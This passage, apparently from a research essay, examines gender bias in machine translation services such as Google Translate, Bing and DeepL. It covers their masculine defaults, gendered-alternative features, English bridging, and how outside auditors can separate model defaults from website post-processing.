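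For *die Managerin*, adding *la gerente* beside *el gerente* would still show the wrong translation, and the label would wrongly suggest that the German doesn't specify a gender. The same is true of the astronaut uncle and of every WinoMT sentence with "he" or "she". The right fix in these cases is a model that keeps the gender given in the source.

It is hard to judge how often each fault occurs in ordinary language from tests that contain only one of them. Rescigno and colleagues counted both in the same texts. They used English sentences from a speech translation test set. For every word that referred to a person, a linguist marked the gender as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. Of 1,559 such words, 909 were ambiguous. TowerInstruct and mBART translated the sentences into Italian, and the linguist marked the genders used in the translations.

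| What happened in the Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous person became masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous person became feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Woman became masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Man became feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Woman stayed feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Man stayed masculine | 173 | 165 |

When a model added a gender, it was masculine 86% of the time for TowerInstruct and 88% for mBART, so the strong masculine default is not limited to artificial test sentences about jobs. Sometimes a model used both genders for the same person. For example, TowerInstruct translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with a feminine word for "dry" and a masculine one for "nice".

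The models changed a person's gender much less often. When the English identified a woman and the Italian showed a gender, TowerInstruct used the wrong one 7% of the time and mBART 22%. On WinoMT, TowerInstruct had failed to give the correct gender for nearly half the women. WinoMT is deliberately difficult, with two people in most sentences and often only a pronoun to tell them apart, so its error rates aren't a good estimate of what users will see.

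In this sample, the models added genders more often than they changed them, by about 31 to 1 for TowerInstruct and 9 to 1 for mBART. That supports offering gendered alternatives, because they can repair added genders, the more common fault. But the sample is small and covers only one language pair, and one of the most common ambiguous words in speech is "I", where the speaker knows their own gender but the text doesn't show it. A service that offered alternatives for all 250 ambiguous people would still have turned 8 women into men with TowerInstruct and 25 with mBART. Both models made this error in a sentence about women who had to leave work because their husbands "wouldn't let them work". The Italian for "married" was feminine, but the word for "them" was masculine.

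## Which languages, sentences and products get alternatives

Gendered alternatives can repair an added gender only where a service shows them, and Google, Microsoft and DeepL all limit where that happens. What users get depends on the two languages, the direction of translation, the length of the text and the product. Even within Google Translate, the results for one Hungarian sentence, "he/she is a doctor", vary widely:

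| What the user entered | Into | What Google showed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ő egy orvos* by itself | English | one version with "she" and one with "he" | August 2020 |
| *ő egy orvos* with five other sentences | English | "he is a doctor" | August 2020 |
| *ő orvos* by itself | Spanish | *él es médico* ("he is a doctor") | published in 2026 |

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, recorded the two English results, and Rózsavári recorded the Spanish one.

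### What the companies have announced

| Date | Service | From | Into | Text | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Google | English | French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish | single words | website |
| December 2018 | Google | Turkish | English | phrases and sentences | website |
| April 2020 | Google | English | Spanish | phrases and sentences | Google Translate |
| April 2020 | Google | Finnish, Hungarian, Persian | English | single sentences | Google Translate |
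| March 2023 | Microsoft | English | French, Italian, Spanish | words and sentences | Bing Search, Bing Translator |
| March 2025 | DeepL (asks the user questions) | English or German | German or English | unclear passages | DeepL Translator, paid version |
| June 2026 | Microsoft (gender on request) | languages its language-model translation supports | the same | text sent by a program | Azure API |

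The Google rows follow the announcements by Kuczmarski and Johnson, which together list eight combinations of source and target language, three of them for single words only. Google Translate supports more than 100 languages, and 100 languages make 9,900 combinations (100 × 99). Many of those don't need alternatives. A translator between Turkish and Finnish, for instance, rarely has to add a gender, because both languages lack gendered pronouns. But Hungarian to Spanish, Turkish to French and Finnish to Italian do need alternatives, and none of these is among the eight. Every pair that Google and Microsoft announced for side-by-side translations includes English.

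Microsoft's feature looks much like Google's. A March 2023 screenshot in Microsoft's *Bing Search* shows the heading "Translations are gender specific" above a feminine and a masculine Spanish version of the sentence about the lawyer. Microsoft planned to add more language pairs.

Google's coverage is no longer easy to check. According to its help page, alternatives for single words exist "in several languages" and alternatives for short phrases and sentences "in fewer languages", with more "coming soon". The page doesn't name the languages or the direction of translation. A user who gets only one version therefore can't tell from the page whether Google leaves out that language pair or the system missed a sentence it should have covered, as the 2018 system did with about 40% of eligible texts.

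### English into German on three websites

Google has extended the feature beyond those eight combinations. Neither announcement mentions German, but Lardelli and colleagues found labeled pairs for English to German when they tested the websites of Google, Bing and DeepL between December 2023 and April 2024. For "settler", Google gave *Siedler* (masculine) and *Siedlerin* (feminine).

The researchers wanted to know whether people could use the three services as dictionaries of gender-fair German, which either names more than one gender or avoids gender. They took nouns for people at random from a community-written German word list and removed those that were already neutral or had several meanings. They translated the remaining 115 into English and entered the singular and plural of each English term on the websites. They compared all three services on the first 20 terms, then continued with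 DeepL alone.

The researchers first entered each noun with "the", because some German nouns show gender only in the article. *Der Bedienstete* is a male employee and *die Bedienstete* a female one. Google and Bing gave only one translation for these entries, so the researchers repeated the test without "the". About three years earlier, Kayser-Bril had found that adding "the" removed the feminine form in French. Losing the alternative when "the" is added is a serious limit, because people type a bare noun mainly when they want to look up a word. In ordinary English sentences, a singular job title nearly always follows "the", "a" or a similar word.

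Bing didn't seem to offer labeled pairs for German at all, which fits Microsoft's announcement. DeepL had no labeled pairs in any language, but it listed more translations for each term. The table counts every translation that the services listed for the first 20 terms:

| Service | Total | Masculine | Feminine | Gender-inclusive or neutral | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, singular | 52 | 32 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
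| Google, plural | 26 | 19 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Bing, singular | 32 | 25 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bing, plural | 37 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepL, singular | 76 | 49 | 17 | 3 | 7 |
| DeepL, plural | 72 | 43 | 2 | 23 | 4 |

Masculine forms made up more than half of the translations in every row. Even where Google showed a pair, the extra synonyms below it were usually masculine. For "settler" it added *der Ansiedler* and *der Kolonist*, without their feminine forms.

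Lardelli and colleagues judged DeepL the most promising of the three services, but these counts support that judgment only for plurals. In the plural, 32% of DeepL's translations were inclusive or neutral, compared with 22% for Bing and 4% for Google. DeepL had no such lead in the singular, and Google's share of feminine forms (25%) was slightly higher than DeepL's (22%). Twenty terms are too few to rank the services with confidence.

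Across all 115 terms, DeepL's translations were about 67% masculine in both the singular and the plural. The feminine share fell from 18% in the singular to 2% in the plural, while the inclusive and neutral share rose from 5% to 26%. German grammar partly explains the rise. The plural *die Vorsitzenden* ("the chairpersons") is the same for men and women, whereas the singular needs a masculine or feminine article. Other plural translations used both the feminine and masculine forms, as in *die Kolleginnen und Kollegen* ("the female and male colleagues"). German administrative texts often use such forms, so DeepL's models may well have learned them from training data.

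The 67% figure covers DeepL's whole list of options, not just the default translation, so a term with three masculine synonyms and one feminine form counts as 75% masculine, whichever form is listed first. The masculine share of default translations could be higher or lower. The plural figure is also hard to interpret as bias, because German speakers traditionally use masculine plurals for mixed groups.

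DeepL's Clarify feature, which asks users about ambiguities such as gender, is also limited. ITdaily reported that at its launch in 2025, only paying DeepL Pro users could use it, and only between English and German. DeepL's product page, *Clarify*, gives the same language pair.

### The Hungarian paragraph of 2021

On March 20, 2021, Dora Vargha posted a Google translation of a Hungarian paragraph on Twitter and accused the company of "everyday sexism". Vargha was then a senior lecturer in medical humanities at the University of Exeter. Comic Sands' *Humanities Scholar Uses Google Translate* (2021) reproduces some of the English:

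- She is beautiful. He is clever.
- She washes the dishes. He builds.
- He makes a lot of money. She is baking a cake.

Each "he" and "she" translates the same neutral pronoun, *ő*. The post spread widely, and a related discussion reached the front page of Reddit. Yet Google had announced feminine and masculine translations from Hungarian to English 11 months earlier.

The feature didn't offer alternatives because the text contained several sentences. According to *Addressing the Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, an article on the controversy in the trade magazine MultiLingual, Google gave two translations of such sentences when users entered them one at a time, but only one translation when users entered more than one sentence together.

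Farkas and Németh had documented this limit seven months before Vargha's post. Google added Hungarian while they were preparing a study of its gender choices, so they had to explain why the study was still worth doing. They gave two examples from August 7, 2020. *Ő egy orvos* by itself produced both versions. When they entered it with five other short sentences on separate lines, Google gave one version of each:

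| Hungarian | English |
|---|---|
| *ő egy orvos* | he is a doctor |
| *ő konferenciát szervez* | he is organizing a conference |
| *ő erős* | he is strong |
| *ő egy bébiszitter* | she is a babysitter |
| *ő főz* | she cooks |
| *ő szép* | she is beautiful |

These two independent accounts also fit Johnson's description of the rewriter as sentence-level. Together they are strong evidence that the feature turned off because of the number of sentences, not the subject or the choice of words.

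Johnson didn't explain why several sentences are a problem, but one likely reason is that the number of possible versions doubles with each ambiguous person. Ten sentences, each about a different person, have 1,024 versions, so showing only an all-"she" version and an all-"he" version would leave out 1,022. Letting the user choose sentence by sentence would solve this, but it would require a different display.

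How long the limit lasted is less certain. *Gender Neutrality in Languages*, a December 2022 post on a personal website, reported that anyone who tried to recreate Vargha's text would now see both versions and a warning. But its example is *o tembel* ("he/she is lazy"), a single Turkish sentence of the kind that Google had covered since 2018. Six months later, Vanmassenhove still got only one version for each of ten sentences based on Vargha's post, and in February 2025 two Finnish sentences entered together still came back with a male doctor and a female nurse. The December 2022 claim was probably a mistaken generalization from single sentences to paragraphs.

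The episode gave the public a partly wrong impression, since Google had already done something about gender in Hungarian translations. But the criticism of the output was fair. People often need to translate a whole paragraph, and the single translation of Vargha's text gave no sign that splitting the text up would reveal alternatives.

### How English gets in between

Many translations between two languages other than English pass through English, a process Google calls "bridging". A Google spokesperson told Kayser-Bril that a translation model needs large numbers of texts in both languages, which often don't exist for a pair such as Polish and Italian. The service may have plenty of Polish-English and English-Italian texts, however, so it translates the Polish into English and then the English into Italian.

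Translating through English can change the gender in two ways. If the source states a gender that English nouns don't mark, the first step removes it and the second can only produce a guess. If the source leaves the gender open and English requires a pronoun, the first step adds a gender and the second keeps it.

| Source | Likely English step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German *der Krankenpfleger* (a male nurse) | the nurse | French *l'infirmière* (a female nurse) |
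| German *die Präsidentin* (a female president) | the president | Italian *il presidente* (a male president) |
| Hungarian *ő szakács* (he/she is a cook) | he is a cook | Spanish *él es cocinero* (he is a cook) |

Bridging also means that offering alternatives for two language pairs doesn't automatically cover a translation that combines them. Since 2020, Google has offered alternatives from Hungarian to English and from English to Spanish. But if a Hungarian-to-Spanish translation goes through English and the first step passes on only "he is a cook", the English sentence states a gender, so a system that looks for ambiguity in the English will find none. To offer both Spanish versions, Google would have to send both English versions to the second step or compare the finished Spanish with the original Hungarian.

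The opposite error is possible for *die Präsidentin*, which is feminine in German but becomes the ambiguous "the president" in English. If Google ran its English-to-Spanish feature on the intermediate English text, it could show a masculine translation as a valid alternative even though the German refers to a woman.

Farkas and Németh noted in 2020 that Google offered alternatives only for translations into English from languages like Hungarian, and not for Hungarian to Spanish or French. They warned that the gender choices made in Hungarian-English translation could affect those pairs too, because English often serves as the intermediate language.

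### Hungarian into Spanish

Rózsavári's results are consistent with this warning. The sentences were as short and simple as those for which Google gives two translations when the target is English, yet each got only one. The job titles were mostly masculine, and work activities such as programming, negotiating and analyzing all got "he".

The translations also contain traces of English. Google often put *un* or *una* ("a") before the job title, as English does. Spanish normally omits the article there, and Rózsavári calls its use an obvious anglicism. Another trace is the translation of *ő együtt érez* ("he/she feels compassion") as *él simpatiza*. The Spanish verb looks like English "sympathizes" but usually means to get along with someone or support a cause. These traces are good circumstantial evidence for an English step, but not proof, because a model that translates directly can also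 learn English habits if much of its training text was translated from English.

Rózsavári also tested 15 plural Hungarian phrases, including "the citizens", "the teachers", "the witnesses" and "the judges and court officials". Google used the masculine plural for all of them. A guide from Spain's Ministry of Justice recommends collective nouns for many such groups, for example *la ciudadanía* ("the citizenry") instead of *los ciudadanos*.

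Most of these translations are acceptable by traditional rules, because the Royal Spanish Academy treats the masculine plural as covering mixed groups. Google's translation of *a bírók és bírónők* ("the judges and women judges") as *los jueces* is harder to defend, because it drops the separate mention of women. Kayser-Bril found the same loss with German, where *vier Historikerinnen und Historiker* ("four female and male historians") became *cuatro historiadores* in Spanish. A reader can still take the Spanish to mean a mixed group, but can't tell that the original mentioned women explicitly.

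Names of organizations lost their feminine forms too. Rózsavári entered a Hungarian translation of *Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia* ("Women Judges and Judges for Democracy"), the name of a Spanish judges' association, and Google returned *Jueces para la Democracia*. The Hungarian word for judges doesn't distinguish women from men, so a translator would have to know the official name to restore *Juezas*.

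### The 440 translations

Kayser-Bril's main experiment measured how often Google lost a gender marked in the source text. It covered the masculine and feminine forms of 11 occupations in German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French. Translating each form from each language into the other four gave 40 translations per occupation (2 × 5 × 4) and 440 in all.

Google got 182 of them wrong, or 41%. It did best on "shop assistant", with 33 of 40 correct, and averaged 56% correct on the other ten occupations. The great majority of the errors turned a feminine form into a masculine one. Kayser-Bril doesn't give the exact number, but 220 of the inputs were feminine. If there were, hypothetically, 150 such errors, Google would have made about two-thirds of the feminine inputs masculine.

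When Google translated a feminine title correctly, the target language often had a single form for both genders, such as Italian *l'insegnante* ("the teacher"), so the model didn't have to preserve the gender to get the word right.

Google had marked 68 of the 182 wrong translations, more than a third, as "verified". According to the spokesperson, the label means that several volunteers in Google's translation community had reviewed a translation and agreed that it was correct. The volunteers may have checked the basic meaning and overlooked the gender, but Google declined to explain in detail how it awarded the label.

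The verified errors also included one unrelated to gender. Google translated French *le chef* ("the boss") into German as *der Führer*, a word that Germans strongly associate with Hitler. The spokesperson traced this to bridging, in which *le chef* became "leader" in English and then *Führer* in German.

But bridging can't fully explain the gender errors. Polish *kierowniczka*, a female manager, came out correctly in all four languages, while *die Chefin*, *la jefa* and other words for a female boss became masculine. If the English step always removed the gender, *kierowniczka* should have become masculine too. Google may have translated it into a gendered English word such as "manageress", or corrected some entries individually. Kayser-Bril concluded that unsystematic errors can be fixed.

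The experiment covered only eleven occupations, and isolated titles give a model little context. Kayser-Bril noted that Google sometimes preserved the gender in longer texts, especially when nearby words were feminine. The test also dates from about 2020, and Google has since changed its models. Every source text stated the gender, so the errors don't show a failure to offer alternatives.

### What software customers get

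The output of the companies' APIs can differ from what their websites show. Google's API gives customers only one translation of a word, and it is unclear whether a program can request a particular gender.

Microsoft's Azure API can return masculine and feminine versions of a translation when a program requests them from a language model. Microsoft also listed a neutral option in the preview version. The settings are optional. In Microsoft's sample code, a single request specifies two French translations, a formal one with the gender set to "male" and another with no gender setting.

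Bing detects ambiguous gender and shows both versions automatically, but Microsoft announced this for only three target languages. Azure's gender settings aren't limited to those three. They help only customers who use a language model and request a gender, and a program that leaves out the setting gets one translation.

DeepL's Clarify needs a person to answer its questions, so a program that translates thousands of product reviews overnight couldn't use it in that form. It is unclear whether DeepL's API offers alternatives or accepts a gender setting.

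The same is true of Amazon Translate, but one test shows what its customers could receive. For *Viés de gênero na tradução automática*, Soares, Gumiel and colleagues (2026) translated the WinoMT sentences from English into Portuguese with Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They collected the translations in August 2022 through aiXplain, an outside platform, and got one per sentence from each service. In 240 of the sentences, the worker's gender was neutral. The services' translations of these were mostly masculine, as were those from three language models the researchers tested later.

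This result shows that if a company used these services at the time to translate its own pages, its readers would have seen only one gender, mostly masculine, and no notice. It doesn't show that the websites would have done better, since Google had announced alternatives for English to Portuguese only for single words, and Microsoft's feature didn't yet exist.

### Documents and web pages

Farkas and Németh reported in August 2020 that Google's function for translating whole documents still gave a single gender. According to its current help page, Google still offers gendered alternatives for single words, short phrases and sentences, but not with all Google Translate options. By that description, an uploaded contract or a translated news page gets no alternatives, even if it contains sentences that would produce two versions if translated alone.

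Web page translation may be the most important gap. Kayser-Bril wrote that since April 2019, Google's Chrome browser has prompted users to translate foreign-language pages, even when the website has its own official translation. Many people therefore read Google's translations without opening Google Translate, where the labels and notices appear.

Alternatives are unnecessary when the rest of a document or page reveals a person's gender and the model uses that information. Their absence affects readers most when the whole text leaves the gender open, as job advertisements and instructions often do. In such a text, a Spanish translation of "The manager must sign the form" will usually use either *el gerente* or *la gerente*, and someone who reads only the translation cannot tell that the English allowed both.

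## Whether outsiders can audit these services

Outside researchers can count the masculine and feminine forms that a translation service returns, but they often can't tell which part of the service produced them. To test for masking, they need to compare the model's default translations with the finished page for the same sentences. A website shows only the finished page. An API may supply the defaults, but they can't be sure that it uses the same model as the website.

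### What the page reveals

An auditor can record the translations on the page, their labels and any notice, or the lack of one. Each result leaves a question open:

| What the page shows | What the auditor learns | What the auditor can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Two labeled versions | The system classified the text as ambiguous | Which version the model produces by default |
| One version with the message "Gender-specific translations are limited" | Other versions may exist | Why the page doesn't show them |
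| One version with no message | A visitor sees one gender | Whether the service doesn't cover these languages, missed the ambiguity or rejected the second version |

A single translation is the hardest result to interpret. Google Research called the final filter in its 2018 system "still quite conservative", so some single translations came from sentences that the system had correctly recognized as ambiguous. An auditor can look for the rule for showing a second translation by changing a sentence a little at a time until that translation disappears. But small changes can also affect which gender the system uses by default. In August 2020, Farkas and Németh found that capitalizing the pronoun or dropping the article in the Hungarian for "he/she is a doctor" could change the English pronoun.

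An auditor can find the default indirectly by sending the sentence to the API or putting it in an uploaded document. Farkas and Németh used Google's document function in April 2020 to translate sentences about 742 occupations, and it returned one pronoun for each. An auditor can also add a second sentence, which turned the alternatives off in the Hungarian tests of 2020. However, the extra sentence may influence the translation, and the API and the document function may run different models from the website.

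### One model with four different scores

The choice of method can change an audit's result. Suppose a model translates 100 ambiguous sentences in each of two language pairs, A and B, and uses the masculine for 80 in each pair. In pair A, the website shows both masculine and feminine versions for 60 sentences, regardless of which gender the model used. In pair B, it never shows both.

In pair A, the 60 sentences with two versions include 48 of the 80 masculine defaults and 12 of the 20 feminine ones. The website therefore shows 32 sentences only in the masculine and 8 only in the feminine. Four auditors could report these results:

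| Method | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the API, which returns only defaults | 80% masculine | 80% masculine |
| Use the website and count two versions as unbiased | 32% masculine | 80% masculine |
| Use the website and leave out sentences with two versions | 80% masculine | 80% masculine |
| Save only the first line on the website | 68% feminine | 80% masculine |

A visitor sees only the masculine translation for 32 of the 100 sentences, so the 32% figure is correct for the page but would be wrong for the model, which has the same default in both pairs.

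The 68% figure is an artifact of Google sorting the versions alphabetically by label. On an English page the feminine version comes first, so a program that saves only the first line counts all 60 pairs as feminine, along with the 8 translations given only in the feminine. With German labels, which put the masculine first, the same program would count 92% as masculine.

Leaving out the pairs gives the right figure for the model only because the website chose sentences without regard to the model's gender choice. Suppose instead that 50 of the sentences are about jobs with a strong male stereotype, and the model makes all 50 masculine. In the other 50, it makes 30 masculine. The total is still 80, and the website still shows two versions for 60 sentences. But the single translations now depend on which sentences get two versions:

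| Sentences with two versions | Masculine alone | Feminine alone | Masculine share of single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 stereotyped, 30 other | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| 45 stereotyped, 15 other | 26 | 14 | 65% |
| 15 stereotyped, 45 other | 38 | 2 | 95% |

If a company fixed the familiar examples about doctors and engineers first, the results could look like the second row and make the model seem fairer than it is. Microsoft's 2023 design could have the opposite effect, because its scoring model may reject a feminine version of a strongly stereotyped job.

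An auditor who has only the website can't distinguish these cases. In the first row, the model's default could be masculine for as few as 32 sentences, if it was feminine for every sentence shown with a pair of translations, or as many as 92, if it was masculine for all of them.

### What a study of 333 words measured

*Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (Mohammadi, Tamborini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the access route matters in practice. The researchers sent 333 single words to Google Translate through its API and classed 157 of them as gender-neutral in English. In Italian, 91 of these became masculine, 32 feminine and 34 stayed neutral. The researchers considered the ratio of nearly three masculine translations to one feminine a first sign of bias in the model.

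The study recorded one translation per word, and the paper doesn't mention gendered alternatives or give the date of the queries. These omissions are serious because the first gendered alternatives Google announced for its website, in 2018, included those for single words translated from English into Italian. A visitor who looked up "architect" might have seen both *architetto* and *architetta*, while the study recorded only *architetto*, so its results describe the API's output rather than the website's.

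The missing alternatives also affected the study's main measure. Mohammadi and colleagues used FastText, a set of word embeddings, to calculate how close each Italian word was to *lei* ("she") and *lui* ("he"). *Architetto* scored 0.33 for *lei* and 0.42 for *lui*, so it counted as leaning male. When the researchers tried *architetta*, it scored 0.49 for *lei* and 0.38 for *lui*, which leans female. The direction of the measured bias therefore depended on which form the API returned.

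Another problem is that the word list includes objects, sports and adjectives as well as words for people. Italian nouns for things have a fixed grammatical gender, unrelated to the gender of any person. The word for "beard", *barba*, is feminine whoever has the beard, but the study counted it as a masculine word that had become feminine. It also counted "maternal" as a feminine word that had become masculine, because Google returned *materno*. But dictionaries normally list Italian adjectives in the masculine, so that is the expected form for a word with no context. The 157 neutral words probably include similar cases, since the full list contains "baseball" and "briefcase". The three-to-one ratio then partly reflects Italian grammar and dictionary conventions.

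Mohammadi and colleagues list among their limitations that they used only one translation system and one embedding model, but not how they accessed the system. Farkas and Németh, by contrast, stated which Google function they used and when, and warned that the system might have changed since. Lardelli and colleagues entered English nouns for people on the services' websites and noted which services gave labeled German pairs. These details let readers work out which part of a service a result describes.

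### When the API and the website disagree

Recent tests of chatbots give a better-controlled comparison between an API and a website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers were 2.1 points more consistent.

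Testing models through the API rather than the website could even reverse their ranking. On a test of social bias called BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). An auditor who used only the API would have wrongly concluded that GPT 5.4 Thinking was the less biased model for people using the website.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website. Chat websites add hidden instructions to each request, and versions of these instructions have circulated publicly. Adding them to the API requests barely changed the average absolute accuracy gap, which went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness and reasoning didn't reliably remove the gap either. The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to "middle layers" between the model and the user, such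 as routing, personalization and post-processing, which auditors can't inspect through either the API or the website.

These figures don't apply directly to translation websites, which lack many of a chatbot's features. Wang and colleagues also couldn't confirm that each website and its matching API ran exactly the same model, which weakens the comparison. An auditor of Google Translate faces the same uncertainty, and that website also has a known step that can add a second translation.

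### Testing a service that keeps changing

A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how two ChatGPT models responded to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using both the website and the API versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating the website's models. When they tested the same API version two months apart, its behavior completely reversed, so a single test would have led to opposite conclusions depending on its date.

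Google's move to Gemini in December 2025 began only in the United States and India, so the same sentence could go to different models in New York and Rome. Google named Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and German among the nearly 20 languages covered but didn't give the full list, so an auditor couldn't tell from the announcement whether English to Italian was included.

Suppose an auditor in Rome found in November 2025 that 80% of single translations were masculine, and another in New York found 60% in January 2026 (invented figures). The new model might explain the difference. So might the location, the test sentences or a change in which sentences got two versions. The auditors could narrow this down by entering the same sentences in both cities on both dates:

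| Location | November 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 80% masculine | 60% masculine | −20 points |
| Rome | 80% masculine | 78% masculine | −2 points |

If the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount, 18 of the 20 points come from something that changed only in the United States. Gemini would be the most likely cause. A gradual rollout can help auditors because places without the new model give them a comparison group.

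The comparison becomes less useful when several changes start in the same countries and apps. On February 26, 2026, Google announced another Gemini update, which added alternative expressions for idioms. It also started in the United States and India, in the Android and iPhone apps, according to jetstream.blog's *Google Translate Gemini Update* (2026). An auditor who ran a second test in March would have had to separate the effects of two changes. Auditors also need results from before a change, and nobody can now test the website as it was in November 2025.

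### An audit that separates the layers

A useful audit would start with matched sentences, each with one small difference. For English to Spanish, a set might look like this:

| Input | What it tests |
|---|---|
| lawyer | whether the service offers both forms of a single word |
| the lawyer | whether adding an article removes one |
| The lawyer is tired. | whether it offers both versions of a short sentence |
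| The lawyer is tired. It is raining. | whether a second sentence turns the alternatives off |
| The woman said, "I am a lawyer." | whether the model follows a stated gender |
| The man said, "I am a lawyer." | the same, for a man |

The last two inputs follow a method from *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), a set of sentences for testing language models in 30 European languages. To find out which of 3,565 English sentences would reveal the speaker's gender in each language, Rowe and colleagues put "The man said" and "The woman said" in front of each one and sent both versions to Google's API. In Italian, the translation of "I gave up easily without a fight" contains *arreso* for a man and *arresa* for a woman. The translation of "I started my own company when I was 18" is the same for both, so it can't show a gender bias in Italian.

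For an audit, this method removes sentences that don't require a choice of gender and supplies masculine and feminine forms for the rest. Software can then compare the translation of the plain sentence with both forms. In the 20 languages that mark gender this way, expert translators agreed with 94.5% of the automatic gender labels they checked. But the method discards pairs that differ in more than one word or by more than two letters, which removes many sentences in Slavic languages. It also works only if the model's translations reflect the words "man" and "woman", so a person should check a sample.

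The auditor would then send every sentence to the website and the API at the same time. Wang and colleagues developed controls that would work here too. They prepared the website and API requests in parallel and submitted them within seconds of each other. They also used a fresh browser with no history for each website request, sent all requests from the same network, and repeated every question five times. A translation audit should also record all the versions, their order and labels, any notice, the page language, the location, and the mode selected in the menu.

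The next step is to check whether the website and the API seem to use the same model. When the website gives only one translation, its gender should match the API's. Some mismatches could be random, and the auditor can estimate how many by sending the same sentences to the API repeatedly. If repeated API translations differ in gender 2% of the time, 200 comparisons should produce about 4 mismatches by chance. Eight or more would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time, so a count that high would suggest that the website and the API use different models or settings.

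When the website shows two gendered versions of a translation, auditors can also compare both with the API's translation. If Google still uses its 2020 rewriter, one version is the model's original translation and should match the API's word for word. A match would also show which version is probably the model's default, which the page doesn't reveal. Frequent mismatches would suggest that the website uses a different model or another method, such as requesting each gender separately.

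A company can show auditors a fairer model than the one it gives its users. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who sees only the company's audit API can't detect this as long as the answers pass the fairness test. The paper proposes comparing the API with another source, such as the public website. In a simulation with income data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Even with those errors, 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries gave a 70% chance of detecting a company that had altered 32% of the relevant answers.

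Gendered alternatives reverse the situation by making the public page look fairer than the API. Comparing the two can reveal a difference in either direction, but here a difference isn't evidence of deception, because Google openly described a step that adds a second version.

If the checks suggest that both routes use the same model, the auditor can combine their results sentence by sentence. In the invented example, the API shows that 80% of the defaults are masculine. The auditor can then calculate that share separately for sentences with and without a second version:

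| Sentences with two versions | Masculine defaults where the page shows both | Masculine defaults where it shows one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 stereotyped, 30 other | 80% | 80% |
| 45 stereotyped, 15 other | 90% | 65% |
| 15 stereotyped, 45 other | 70% | 95% |

A gap between the two percentages shows that the service treats masculine and feminine defaults differently, even if the auditor doesn't know the exact rule. For pair A, the auditor would report 60% coverage, an 80% masculine default, and single translations for 40 sentences, 32 masculine and 8 feminine. For pair B, the auditor would report 0% coverage and the same 80% default. Averaging the pairs would give 30% coverage, which is not accurate for either pair.

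Bias is harder to measure when a service offers alternatives for most ambiguous sentences, because few single translations remain to sample. In pair A, a random sample of 40 single translations would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. At 95% coverage, an auditor would have to enter 8,000 ambiguous sentences to get 400 single translations. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 website queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that pace, entering 8,000 sentences once would take almost a week nonstop. Website terms may also prohibit automated queries, and entering thousands of sentences by hand is rarely practical.

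An audit also needs a benchmark for the default. Any fixed pronoun will be wrong for some workers in a mixed occupation, so Farkas and Németh measure bias against the best fixed answer:

B = (E − E₀) / E₀

E is the percentage of workers whose gender the translation gets wrong, and E₀ is the lowest percentage that any fixed answer can achieve. If 60% of the workers in a job are women, "she" scores 0 and "he" scores (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5.

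An audit's result also depends on the comparison data. Google used the less common gender for 35% of the occupations according to Hungarian census figures and 44% according to US figures, although the US comparison covered fewer job categories. Auditors should therefore publish their raw counts and name their benchmark so that others can apply a different one.

### What companies could disclose

This design relies on black-box access, meaning the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not how the system produces them. Researchers disagree about how much an audit can establish this way. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object that auditors can't study the parts of a system, such as output filters, separately. They also warn that developers who know the test questions can change their system's answers to them without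 fixing the underlying fault.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider black-box access the minimum that auditors should get. It produces evidence about the system's actual behavior, costs relatively little and doesn't expose the company's code or data. The same test still works after the company replaces its model. But they accept that black-box tests can't establish what the developers intended and that some audits need more information.

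An auditor wouldn't need the model's internal numbers to find out whether the post-processing behind gendered alternatives masks its bias. Black-box access at two points, before and after the post-processing, would be enough. Casper and colleagues report that in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google called input/output auditing a better way to verify a system's performance than access to source code. Auditing the post-processing this way would require access to both its input and its output.

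Four disclosures would settle most of the questions that the page leaves open:

| Disclosure | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The model's default translation, returned together with the final result | Which gender the model chose behind each pair |
| A reason whenever there is only one version: languages not covered, no ambiguity found, or second version rejected | Why the alternative is missing |
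| The model's name and version, on the website and in the API | Whether both use the same model, and when it changed |
| Coverage and precision for each language pair, with the test sentences | How well the feature works in each pair |

Google has published some figures of the last kind, such as the 60% recall for Turkish in 2018 and the 97% average precision that Johnson reported in 2020. But an average can hide a weak language pair. For example, three pairs at 99% and one at 91% would average 97%.

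Companies would probably object first that their rules for showing alternatives are trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept intellectual property as a legitimate interest, along with security, privacy and cost. But Google has already published the main steps of two designs, and a short reason such as "second version rejected" would reveal much less than those descriptions.

The objection that providing a default translation would require extra computation is weak for the designs that Google and Microsoft have described, because their systems produce one anyway. It is stronger for Apple's design, in which the model writes both gendered forms into one translation. Apple could instead report which form had the higher probability. Cen and Alur call access to this kind of limited internal information "gray-box access".

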